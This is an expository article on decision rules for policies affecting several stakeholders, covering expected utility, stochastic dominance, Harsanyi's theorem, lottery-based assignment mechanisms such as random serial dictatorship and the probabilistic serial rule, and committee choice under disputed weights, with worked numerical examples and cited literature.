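# Dominance rules and expected-utility maximisation when policies affect several stakeholders with uncertain preferences

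## The decision rules and what each needs to know

Expected-utility maximisation and dominance reasoning are two ways to choose a policy whose outcome is uncertain. Someone who maximises expected utility gives each possible outcome a number, averages each policy's numbers weighted by their probabilities, and picks the policy with the highest average. Someone who reasons by dominance doesn't need exact numbers, and discards a policy only if another policy beats it on every set of numbers that fits the evidence. Both approaches are harder to follow when a planner chooses for several stakeholders (the people or groups whose interests the policy should serve) than when one person chooses for themselves.

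Suppose a town council has to adopt a flood plan. The plan is a policy because it specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, such as when to close the barrier and which streets to evacuate. The council does not know how much rain will fall, so the outcome of any plan is uncertain. It also does not know how residents compare a week in a school gym with a flooded ground floor, so their preferences are uncertain too. Even if it knew both, it would still have to decide how much weight to give a gain for the farms upstream against a loss for the shops downstream. Rainfall records help with the outcomes and surveys help with the preferences, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle the weights.

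### Expected utility

A prospect is the probability distribution over outcomes that a policy gives, either to one stakeholder or overall. If outcome $x_i$ has probability $p_i$ and utility $u(x_i)$, the expected utility of the prospect is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

Utilities are usually derived from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out. The theorem makes four assumptions about a person's preferences between prospects. The person can compare any two prospects (completeness). If they find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they find A at least as good as C (transitivity). If one prospect lies between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is equally good (continuity). Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the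 same proportion, never changes their order (independence). A person whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks prospects as if by expected utility, for some function $u$. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and its unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

A ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to produce such a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. One is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, which reverses the order of the gambles.

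Assigning the numbers requires asking people about gambles. In an example from the same entry, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If that person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their scale. But two people may give identical answers even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad of three poor options. The procedure therefore yields a scale for each person but no way to convert one person's scale into another's.

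### Stochastic dominance

Suppose a stakeholder may end up with a bad, a middling or a good outcome. Bad gets utility 0 and good gets 1, which merely chooses a zero and a unit. The utility of middling, $m$, lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and is a real fact about the stakeholder, which the planner may not know. Three policies are on offer:

| Policy | Bad | Middling | Good | At least middling | Expected utility |
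|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | $0.6 + 0.3m$ |
| Y | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | $0.5 + 0.3m$ |
| Z | 0% | 80% | 20% | 100% | $0.2 + 0.8m$ |

X is ahead of Y by 0.1 whatever the value of $m$. But Z beats X if $0.2 + 0.8m > 0.6 + 0.3m$, that is, if $m$ exceeds 0.8, and loses to X if $m$ is below 0.8.

We can tell that X is better than Y without calculating any utilities, because X gives a higher chance of reaching at least the middling outcome (90 per cent against 80) and a higher chance of reaching the good one (60 against 50). One prospect first-order stochastically dominates another, as X does Y, if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Neither X nor Z dominates the other, because Z gives a higher chance of reaching at least the middling outcome and X gives a higher chance of reaching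 the good one.

The agreement between the two methods is no accident. One prospect stochastically dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function, meaning every function that gives better outcomes higher numbers, gives it the higher expected utility. To see why, think of the outcomes as rungs on a ladder. Expected utility is the utility of the bottom rung plus, for each step up, the height of the step times the chance of getting at least that far. For the three policies above this comes to

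$$EU = m \cdot P(\text{at least middling}) + (1-m)\cdot P(\text{good}).$$

Every step has a positive height, so if one prospect has at least as high a chance as another at every rung, and a higher chance at one of them, its sum is larger however tall the steps are. But if it has a lower chance at some rung, its sum is smaller under a utility function that puts nearly all of the ladder's height into that step. Setting $m$ close to 1 makes X's sum smaller than Z's in this way.

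Xu and Liesiö (2026), in *Optimization models for cumulative prospect theory under incomplete preference information*, write the same condition as $F_X(t) \le F_Y(t)$ at every level $t$, where the cumulative distribution function $F_X(t)$ is the chance that X delivers $t$ or less. They credit the idea to papers from 1962 and 1969. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, its use goes back to 1932, but its wide application in economics and finance dates from 1969–1970. The principle is appealing even if expected utility is not the right theory of choice. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats it as a minimal principle, compatible with a very wide range of attitudes to risk, and extends the equivalence to some of expected utility's rivals.

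The drawback is that many pairs of prospects go unranked. Levy (1998), in *Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules*, says that full information about preferences gives a complete ordering, and partial information only a partial one. Extra information can allow more pairs to be ranked. If the planner learns that $m$ is above 0.8, every remaining utility function favours Z, so Z ranks above X. A weaker assumption, common in finance, is that people are averse to risk, so that each further step up in a measured outcome such as income adds less utility than the step before. Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement among all increasing utility functions of this shape. In the example, if the three outcomes were equally spaced incomes, risk aversion would confine $m$ to values of at least 0.5. That range still includes values on both sides of 0.8, so X and Z would remain unranked. Almost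 stochastic dominance also shrinks the set of utility functions, but leaves out only the extreme ones.

A planner who dislikes gaps can instead treat $m$ as one more uncertain quantity and average over it. If all values between 0 and 1 seem equally likely, the average $m$ is 0.5, X scores 0.75 and Z scores 0.6, so X wins. This is a good way to get an answer, but it requires two things that dominance did not. The first is a probability distribution over the stakeholder's possible preferences. The second, which is easier to miss, is the assumption that the distance from bad to good counts for the same under every hypothesis about the stakeholder. Setting the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 was harmless while $m$ was a single number, but it becomes a substantive assumption once the planner averages across different values of $m$.

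### Which policies are permissible

A policy is permissible if the decision rule does not exclude it. A planner who maximises expected utility will normally have one permissible policy, or several that tie. For a planner who only applies dominance, every policy in the undominated set is permissible. This set contains the policies that no available policy dominates, which in the example are X and Z. X and Z are both permissible, but that does not make them equally good. If they were exactly tied, any improvement to X should break the tie. But moving one percentage point of X's probability from bad to good gives a new policy that dominates X and still does not dominate Z.

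People can disagree about how many options to exclude when the planner has a set of candidate utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two rules using options A, B and C, where one candidate function ranks them in that order and the other in reverse. The more permissive rule excludes an option only if a single rival beats it on every candidate function, so all three survive. The stricter rule, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps only options that come out best on at least one candidate function, so it excludes B.

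How much this matters depends on whether the planner may randomise. Suppose A is worth 1 on one utility function and 0 on the other, C is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and B is worth 0.4 on both. A coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, which beats B, so the permissive rule excludes B as well. If B were worth 0.6 on both, the permissive rule would keep it even with the coin toss available. B would also be the best option on the average of the two functions, if the planner counted that average as a candidate.

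### Several stakeholders and Harsanyi's theorem

With more than one stakeholder, the least controversial principle is Pareto's: a change is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under uncertainty, *ex ante* Pareto applies this principle to prospects, before the uncertainty resolves, while *ex post* Pareto applies it to final outcomes. A policy is Pareto efficient, in either sense, if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one.

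Suppose two stakeholders can either each receive a sure utility of 0.4 or toss a coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so *ex ante* Pareto favours it. *Ex post* Pareto leaves the final outcomes unranked, because however the coin lands, one stakeholder gets more than 0.4 and the other gets less. It therefore does not contradict *ex ante* Pareto in this case. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that a planner can hold to both as long as everyone uses the same probabilities.

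Neither version tells the council what to do when a plan helps the farms and hurts the shops. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that comes surprisingly close to an answer, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a common stock of lotteries, so that all share the same probabilities. It has three assumptions:

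1. Each stakeholder's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall ranking, which is the planner's, obeys them too.
3. *Ex ante* Pareto holds: if a prospect is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

It follows that the planner must rank policies by the expectation of a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities,

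$$W = \sum_i a_i\,u_i, \qquad a_i > 0,$$

which is a scalar objective: a single number whose expectation the planner maximises.

The argument starts from a list of the stakeholders' expected utilities under each policy. By Pareto, two policies with the same list are equally good overall, so the overall value can depend only on the list. If the planner randomises between two policies, each stakeholder's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its values under the two. The same is true of the overall value, because the planner also obeys expected utility. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect how policies rank) preserves all such averages, and Pareto makes the weights positive. Harsanyi remarked in a note that his own version needed an additional postulate to exclude negative weights.

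Harsanyi's assumptions sound mild for such a strong result, and people have since questioned them. Egalitarians have criticised the second assumption. With one indivisible prize, two stakeholders and equal weights, the weighted sum gives the same value to handing the prize to one stakeholder as to tossing a coin for it, and many people think the coin toss is fairer. The assumption of shared probabilities matters too. When people hold different beliefs, the Pareto principle forces the planner to ignore some of them. Nakamura (2025) examines this problem under several models of belief in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber derive general versions of the expected sum from weak dominance conditions on risk and on individuals, so the sum does not depend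 on Harsanyi's axioms alone.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose one plan gives the farms 1 and the shops 0, and another gives the farms 0 and the shops 0.6. With equal weights, the council should choose the first plan. If the shops count double, it should choose the second, by 1.2 to 1. Both choices satisfy every assumption. Insisting on equal weights doesn't solve the problem, because the unit of each stakeholder's scale is arbitrary, and running the shops' scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 has the same effect as doubling their weight. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi established weighted utilitarianism at most, and Harsanyi allowed that value judgments might influence the relative weights.

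The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the sum of utilities in the theorem need not be a sum of well-being. If $m$ is 0.8, the stakeholder would swap the middling outcome for an 80 per cent chance of the good one and a 20 per cent chance of the bad, but the middling outcome need not put their well-being 80 per cent of the way from bad to good. Greaves replies that the older notion of well-being probably had no definite numerical scale, in which case the disagreement is about words. For a planner, the $u_i$ in the formula record how people would trade risks, and reading anything more into them requires a separate argument.

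### Three tests that are easy to confuse

People use the word "dominance" for several comparisons between policies that affect more than one stakeholder, and they can give different verdicts.

Person-by-person dominance holds if each stakeholder's own prospect under one policy is equal to or stochastically dominates their prospect under the other, with dominance for at least one. Pareto on expected utilities is *ex ante* Pareto applied with the stakeholders' actual utility functions: no one's expected utility is lower and someone's is higher. Dominance of the total means adding up everyone's utilities in each outcome and applying stochastic dominance to the distribution of the sum. All of them require probabilities, and beyond that they differ a good deal:

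| Rule | What else the planner has to know | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Person-by-person dominance | Each stakeholder's ranking of outcomes | Partial |
| Pareto on expected utilities | Each stakeholder's utility function, on any scale | Partial |
| Dominance of the total | Utility functions on a common scale (so the weights), and how the stakeholders' fortunes move together | Partial |
| Maximising a scalar objective | Utility functions on a common scale (so the weights) | Complete |

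Person-by-person dominance guarantees a Pareto improvement for every set of utility functions that fits the stakeholders' rankings. However, a change can be a Pareto improvement under their actual utility functions without person-by-person dominance. Suppose two stakeholders, each with $m = 0.9$, both move from X to Z. Each one's expected utility rises from 0.87 to 0.92, but Z does not dominate X for either of them. A planner who knew only their rankings could not tell that both wanted the change.

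Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, distinguish two senses of "efficient". They call an allocation ambiguously efficient if no other allocation dominates it person by person, which makes it Pareto efficient for some utility functions consistent with the rankings. An unambiguously efficient allocation must be Pareto efficient for all such functions, which is a much stronger requirement.

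The "for some" half of this holds well beyond rankings. Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, allows any set of plausible utility functions for each stakeholder, provided that the set contains every average of its members and (roughly) leaves out its own boundary. When the planner chooses among lotteries over a finite list of policies, a lottery is undominated if no other is guaranteed to be a Pareto improvement on it. Carroll shows that every undominated lottery maximises a weighted sum of utilities for some plausible utility functions and some positive weights. The condition about averages is necessary. If the planner knows only that the only stakeholder is not indifferent between two policies, a fair coin toss between them is undominated, although no plausible utility function makes it best. Carroll argues that the theorem justifies treating undominated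 lotteries as efficient when preferences are incompletely known. This standard is fairly lenient, since the utility functions and weights that make a policy best may be ones that nobody actually has.

Dominance of the total can disagree with both of the other tests. A policy that takes 0.3 from the shops and gives 0.4 to the farms raises the total for certain, but the shops lose. The reverse can also happen. Suppose one policy gives a good outcome, worth 1, to one of two stakeholders, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. A second policy gives both of them the good outcome with probability 60 per cent, and otherwise gives nothing to either. Each stakeholder's chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, so the second policy dominates person by person. But the total is certain to be 1 under the first policy and has a 40 per cent chance of being 0 under the second, so the second policy does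 not dominate on the total. A planner sufficiently averse to risk in the total would refuse the change, against the wishes of both stakeholders. A planner who maximises the expected total would accept it, since the expected total rises from 1 to 1.2.

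## Assigning scarce places by lottery when only rankings are known

Schools and housing offices often have fewer good places than people who want them. A place can't be split, so the only way to treat two people with equal claims alike is to hold a lottery that gives them the same chances. A planner could design a better lottery by finding out how strongly each person prefers one place to another. But Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez point out in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* that preferences over lotteries are often difficult to obtain, and that real procedures usually rely on rankings of the places. The planner then knows only enough to apply person-by-person dominance.

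A policy in this setting is a table with a row for each person and a column for each place. Each entry is the person's chance of getting that place, so each row is one person's prospect. When there are as many places as people, every row and every column adds up to 1.

### Picking in random order

The simplest procedure is to draw a random order and let each person in turn take their favourite among the places left. Economists call this random serial dictatorship, or random priority. Nobody gains by misstating their ranking, because the ranking they report doesn't affect their position in the order, and an honest ranking gets them the best place still available. The final assignment is Pareto efficient whatever the order.

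Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) showed in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* that the lottery as a whole can still be worse than another for everyone. Aziz (2016) sets out their example in *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance*. It has four people and four places. Persons 1 and 2 rank the places a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

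Person 1 gets a if they pick first (probability 1/4), or if they pick second and person 2 did not pick first (1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6), for a total of 5/12. They get b if person 2 picks first and they pick second, which has probability 1/12. The first two picks always take a and b, so person 1 gets c if they pick third (1/4), or if they pick fourth and person 2 did not pick third (1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6), again for a total of 5/12. The remaining 1/12 is the probability that they get d.

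| Procedure | People | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Random order | 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probabilistic serial | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under the random order, person 1 has a 1/12 chance of b and person 3 has a 1/12 chance of a, and each would rather have the other's. They can't swap after the draw, because person 1 gets b only if person 2 picks first and person 1 second, and person 3 gets a only if person 4 picks first and person 3 second, which can't both happen in the same draw. But they could exchange their chances before the draw. If everyone makes this exchange and the similar one between c and d, the result is the lower half of the table.

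The change raises each person's chance of their first choice from 5/12 to 1/2, leaves their chance of getting one of their top two at 1/2, and raises their chance of avoiding their last choice from 11/12 to 1. The new lottery therefore dominates the old one for all four. For persons 1 and 2, the gain in expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{12}\,[u(a)-u(b)] + \tfrac{1}{12}\,[u(c)-u(d)],$$

which is positive for any utilities that fit their ranking. The planner can recommend the change without knowing any of them.

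Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery ordinally efficient if no other lottery dominates it person by person. They proved that a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when it has no trading cycle, meaning a ring of people in which each has some chance of a place but prefers one that the next person has some chance of getting. Letting people pick in random order is prone to such cycles. As Aziz explains, it gives every Pareto-efficient assignment some probability. If any mixture of those assignments contains a trading cycle, the random-order lottery contains it too.

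### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's solution, the probabilistic serial rule, produces the better lottery directly. The rule treats each place as a cake. Everyone starts eating their favourite cake at the same time, each at a speed of one cake per hour. When a cake runs out, the people eating it move on to their favourite among those left. After an hour, each person has eaten the equivalent of one whole cake, and the fraction they ate of each cake is their chance of getting that place.

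In the example, persons 1 and 2 eat a while persons 3 and 4 eat b. Both cakes run out after half an hour. Persons 1 and 2 would turn to b next, but none is left, so they share c. Persons 3 and 4 share d.

The rule never produces a trading cycle. Someone who eats part of x although they prefer y must have started on x after y ran out, so y ran out before x. In a cycle, each place would have to run out before the previous one, so the first would have to run out before itself. The rule also prevents envy. Until both of a person's top two places have run out, they eat only from those two, and nobody eats faster, so nobody else gets a larger total share of those two. The same is true of their top one, top three and so on. So by their own ranking, each person's prospect equals or dominates everyone else's.

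However, people can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank three places a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If everyone is honest, person 1 gets a, b and c with chances 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If person 1 pretends to like b best, they start on b, move to a when b runs out, and end up with chances 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, their expected utility is 0.65 from honesty and 0.70 from lying.

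A different rule based on rankings would not remove the difficulty. *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) recounts Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that no rule is ordinally efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof. Symmetric means that people with the same ranking get the same prospect. Strategy-proof means that reporting honestly always gives a person a prospect that equals or dominates any they could get by lying. A planner who insists on both properties must therefore accept dominated lotteries for some rankings. *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2025) settled a longstanding question by showing that random serial dictatorship is not the only symmetric, strategy-proof rule whose final assignments are always Pareto efficient. It also showed that no strategy-proof rule that is boundedly invariant can dominate random serial dictatorship.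 A rule is boundedly invariant if the way a person orders the places below x has no effect on anyone's chance of x.

The conflict matters less when there are many identical places, as with seats in a large school. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, describe earlier results showing that the two procedures converge as the number of identical places of each type grows, and that with enough of them, people no longer benefit from misreporting their rankings under the serial rule.

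### When everyone wants the same places

Now suppose three people all prefer place a to b and b to c. Both procedures give each person a 1/3 chance of each place. No other lottery dominates this one, because the three people's chances of a must add up to 1, as must their chances of c, so raising one person's chance of a lowers someone else's. Every possible lottery is undominated here, including one that gives a to person 1 for certain.

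Suppose that person 1 values the places at 1, 0.9 and 0, and person 2 values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Person 1 is almost as happy with b as with a, while for person 2 b is little better than c. Person 1 can give person 2 a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c in exchange for person 2's whole 1/3 chance of b:

| Person | Prospect before | Expected utility before | Prospect after | Expected utility after |
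|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.633 | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | 0.767 |
| 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.367 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.5 |

Person 3 keeps the same chances as before. The trade is a Pareto improvement, but a planner who sees only the rankings cannot recognise it. Each trader gets a higher chance of one good outcome and a lower chance of another, so neither trader's new prospect dominates their old one. If the two traders' utilities were swapped, the same trade would harm them both.

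Averaging over the unknown utilities helps only if the planner can tell the people apart. Suppose the planner scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and uses the same probability distribution over the value of b for everyone, with an average of 0.5. The expected total utility is then 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 under every lottery, so a planner who maximises it is indifferent among them.

To find the trade, the planner has to ask about strength of preference. In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a way to use the answers. Each person gets the same budget of artificial money and buys chances of places at prices that balance supply and demand. Suppose person 3 has the same utilities as person 2, and all three people have one token each. If a costs two tokens, b costs one and c is free, person 1 buys b outright, and the other two each buy a half chance of a and take a half chance of c. Person 1's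 expected utility rises to 0.9 and the others' rise to 0.5. Nobody envies anyone, since they could all afford each other's purchases. But people may misstate their utilities, and Heo and colleagues cite Zhou's 1990 proof that no rule can be strategy-proof, Pareto efficient in expected utilities and symmetric, even when people report utilities. Garg and colleagues note that finding the right prices is also computationally hard in general.

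### Efficient for some utilities, or for all

An ordinally efficient lottery can therefore leave everyone worse off than they need be. Heo and colleagues, in the October 2026 revision of their paper, explain this by comparing two definitions of efficiency. A lottery is efficient under the first, which they trace to Pareto, if no change would make people better off without making anyone worse off, and under the second, which they trace to Edgeworth, if every change makes someone worse off. The definitions are equivalent when each person can rank every pair of prospects, but they differ when the planner can compare prospects only by stochastic dominance. Pareto's then becomes ambiguous efficiency, the "for some" standard, which is the same as ordinal efficiency. Edgeworth's becomes unambiguous efficiency, the "for all" standard, which requires every other lottery to give at least one person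 a prospect that their present one dominates.

The equal split among three people is ambiguously efficient but not unambiguously efficient, because the trade between persons 1 and 2 gives nobody a dominated prospect.

Carroll's theorem about undominated lotteries generalises a result that McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved for assignments based on rankings. The equal split is efficient exactly when b is worth the same to all three people, which the planner has no particular reason to believe. In that case the sum of their expected utilities is fixed, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. But if b is worth $m_1$ to one person and a smaller amount $m_2$ to another, they can always find a trade that benefits both. The first person gets a small chance of b from the second and, for each unit of it, gives $r$ units of a and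 $1-r$ units of c in return. The first person gains $m_1 - r$ per unit and the second gains $r - m_2$, so both gain for any $r$ between $m_2$ and $m_1$.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, had earlier applied the "for all" standard to voting, where the whole community gets the same outcome. He required a scheme's lotteries to be Pareto optimal for every set of utilities consistent with the ballots. He proved that with at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof schemes that meet this standard are dictatorships. His proof starts from the result that a strategy-proof scheme with Pareto-optimal outcomes must pick a dictator at random, with fixed probabilities. Suppose two voters each have a half chance of deciding, and one ranks the alternatives x, y, z while the other ranks them z, y, x. If each values their first choice at 1 and their last at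 0, the lottery between x and z gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If both value y at 0.6, both would prefer to have y for certain. These utilities are consistent with the ballots, so a scheme can meet the standard only if one voter always decides.

Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2014) propose a criterion between these two. It ranks one lottery above another if the first is efficient for every set of utilities for which the second is efficient, and for at least one other set.

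### What equal treatment costs

The stronger standard doesn't always conflict with fairness. In the four-person example, the serial rule's lottery meets the standard and treats people with the same ranking alike. Everyone's top two places are a and b, and each person has a 1/2 chance of getting one of them. If a change to someone's prospect doesn't raise this chance, the old prospect dominates the new one. But the chance can't rise for some people without falling for others.

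Once three people submit the same ranking, no lottery can treat them alike and be unambiguously efficient. Heo and colleagues prove that under an unambiguously efficient lottery, no two people can both have a chance at the same three places. If they rank the three in the same order, they might gain from the kind of trade described above, and if they rank them differently, they can simply swap. But three people with identical prospects must all have a chance at the same three or more places, because two places are enough for only two people. Planners are most likely to hold a lottery in this kind of situation, when many people want the same few places in the same order.

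Heo and colleagues' worst case shows how large the loss can be. Everyone ranks $n$ places in the same order, so symmetry gives each person a $1/n$ chance of each. Person 1 values the first place at 1, the second at almost 1, and the rest at almost nothing. Everyone else values the first place at 1 and all the others at almost nothing. Person 1's expected utility is about $2/n$. The others hardly care about their chances of the second place, so person 1 can get nearly all of these in exchange for their own chances of the lower places and a small part of their chance of the first. Person 1's expected utility then rises to nearly 1, and nobody else loses. It rises from about 0.2 with ten people and from about 0.02 with a hundred, so with a hundred people person 1 loses almost the whole difference in value between the best place and the worst under equal treatment.

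This example depends on extreme utilities and measures the loss to one person. Garg and colleagues give a more reassuring result for the group. If utilities are non-negative, no other lottery can make everyone's expected utility more than $\ln n + 1$ times what it is under the serial rule, a factor of about 5.6 for a hundred people. The worst case above is consistent with this limit because only person 1 gains. Earlier work found cases where the loss grows in proportion to $\ln n$.

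Smaller inefficiencies don't require unusual preferences. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) discuss an example with four people, three of whom rank the places a, b, c, d while the fourth ranks them b, a, c, d. If everyone values their places at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, some lottery raises the fourth person's expected utility from 1.75 under the serial rule to 1.875 and leaves the others at about 1.58. They also report simulations in which people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better place. Some other lottery was better for everyone than the serial rule's in more than a quarter of the randomly generated sets of rankings for four people, and in more than 90 per cent for seven. Unlike the example, the simulations don't use expected utility, and these percentages depend on how they compare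 lotteries.

### Truthful rules that meet the stronger standard

A planner who wants unambiguous efficiency can use only a little randomness. One option is to let people pick in turn, drawing the order at random from a few possible orders instead of all of them. Heo and colleagues show that these orders may differ only in which of two adjacent people picks first. Ordinal efficiency allows somewhat more randomness, such as shuffling three adjacent people.

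They also identify all the rules that are unambiguously efficient and strategy-proof and that meet three further conditions: the rule satisfies bounded invariance, relabelling the places makes no difference, and people can't change what others get without changing what they get themselves. These rules are "hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies". At each step either one person takes the best prospect available from the remaining chances, or two people toss a coin, possibly a weighted one, for who chooses first. A pair may choose only when no remaining place is partly taken. Who comes next may depend on who has already chosen and on how many places each pair of them might both get.

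In one example with five people, persons 1 and 2 choose first, with a coin weighted two to one in favour of person 2. Both most want place a. Person 1 gets it with probability 1/3 and otherwise takes e, and person 2 gets it with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes b. Person 5 then chooses alone and takes the remaining 2/3 chance of b and a 1/3 chance of c. Person 4 takes the remaining 1/3 chance of e and 2/3 chance of c. Person 3 gets d, their last choice, for certain.

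With three people who all rank the places in the order a, b, c, one such rule has persons 1 and 2 toss a coin for a, gives b to the loser, and gives c to person 3. With the utilities from the earlier example, persons 1 and 2 have expected utilities of 0.95 and 0.55, but person 3 is certain to get the worst place. Drawing lots first to decide who gets c would be fairer, but before that draw each person would have a 1/3 chance of each place. This is the equal split again, with the same unused gains from trade.

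## A committee that cannot agree on weights

In the lotteries above, the planner did not know how strongly people preferred one place to another. A committee can know every stakeholder's expected utility under every policy and still be unable to choose, because its members disagree about how much each stakeholder should count. Suppose there are two stakeholders and three policies. Policy A gives the first stakeholder an expected utility of 10 and the second 0, B gives them 0 and 10, and C gives them 4 each. If the first stakeholder has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the weighted sums are

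$$A:\ 10w, \qquad B:\ 10(1-w), \qquad C:\ 4.$$

A beats C only if $w$ is above 0.4, and B beats C only if $w$ is below 0.6, so neither beats C at every weight. But C is not best at any weight, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each stakeholder an expected score of 5, which beats C at every weight.

### Three rules

Call a weight admissible if the committee has not ruled it out. Whether C is permissible depends on which rule the committee follows:

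- Maximality, the permissive rule from the first section, excludes a policy if a single rival scores higher at every admissible weight.
- E-admissibility (E for "expectation"), Levi's stricter rule, excludes a policy unless it is best, or tied for best, at some admissible weight.
- Mixture dominance excludes a policy if some lottery over the available policies scores higher at every admissible weight.

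| Admissible weights | Available policies | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits | Mixture dominance permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C, coin toss | A, B, coin toss | A, B, coin toss | A, B, coin toss |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B | A, B |

The coin toss is E-admissible because it ties with A and B when $w$ is exactly 0.5.

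The survey *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality back to Robert Aumann in 1962 and names Peter Walley as its advocate. Decision theorists designed both maximality and E-admissibility for unknown probabilities, but disputed weights pose the same mathematical problem, since weights and probabilities are both non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the numbers above, divided by ten, for three bets on an event whose probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

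### Policies that are never best

If the admissible weights form an unbroken range that includes its endpoints, E-admissibility and mixture dominance rule out the same options. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an option is not best at any weight in such a range, some mixture of the options that are best at one or more of those weights beats it at all of them.

We can see why by imagining a game in which the committee picks a lottery over A and B, an opponent picks the weight, and the committee's payoff is the lottery's lead over C. If the opponent moved first, the committee could always answer with A or B and lead by at least 1. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the committee can guarantee the same lead when it moves first, if it can randomise. So some lottery leads C by at least 1 at every weight, and that lottery is the fair coin toss. *Dominance and potential optimality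 in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers any linear restriction on the weights, such as "the first stakeholder counts at least as much as the second", and uses linear programming to find the winning lottery.

The agreement can break down if the range has gaps, as in the first section's example of an option worth 0.6 on both utility functions. The same thing happens here if the committee admits only one member's $w$ of 0.9 and another's of 0.1, and a policy D that gives each stakeholder 6 replaces C. D is neither member's first choice, but no lottery between A and B is better than D for both members. If the committee also admits the weights in between, D becomes E-admissible, since it is best whenever $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Schervish and colleagues note that it is controversial whether a set of probabilities should always include the averages of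 its elements. Including them seems reasonable for a committee that has to compromise, because otherwise E-admissibility would exclude the most obvious compromise.

### Whether to toss the coin

If the committee can't randomise, maximality allows C and E-admissibility rules it out. At every weight, either A or B scores higher than C, but the committee can't tell which without knowing the right weight. If it chose A and the right weight turned out to be 0, it would fall 10 points short of the best policy, while with C it can never fall more than 6 short. A planner who judges each policy by its lowest score over the full range of weights would also choose C, because C always scores 4, while A and B can both score 0.

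In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) gives a similar case with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands, has the best worst case of the six, and maximality permits it. But choosing at random between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that the sure bet should perhaps not count as optimal, and points out that a mixture can never beat an E-admissible option in this way. The argument is convincing if the planner could use the mixture, but weaker if, say, the law forbids deciding by lot.

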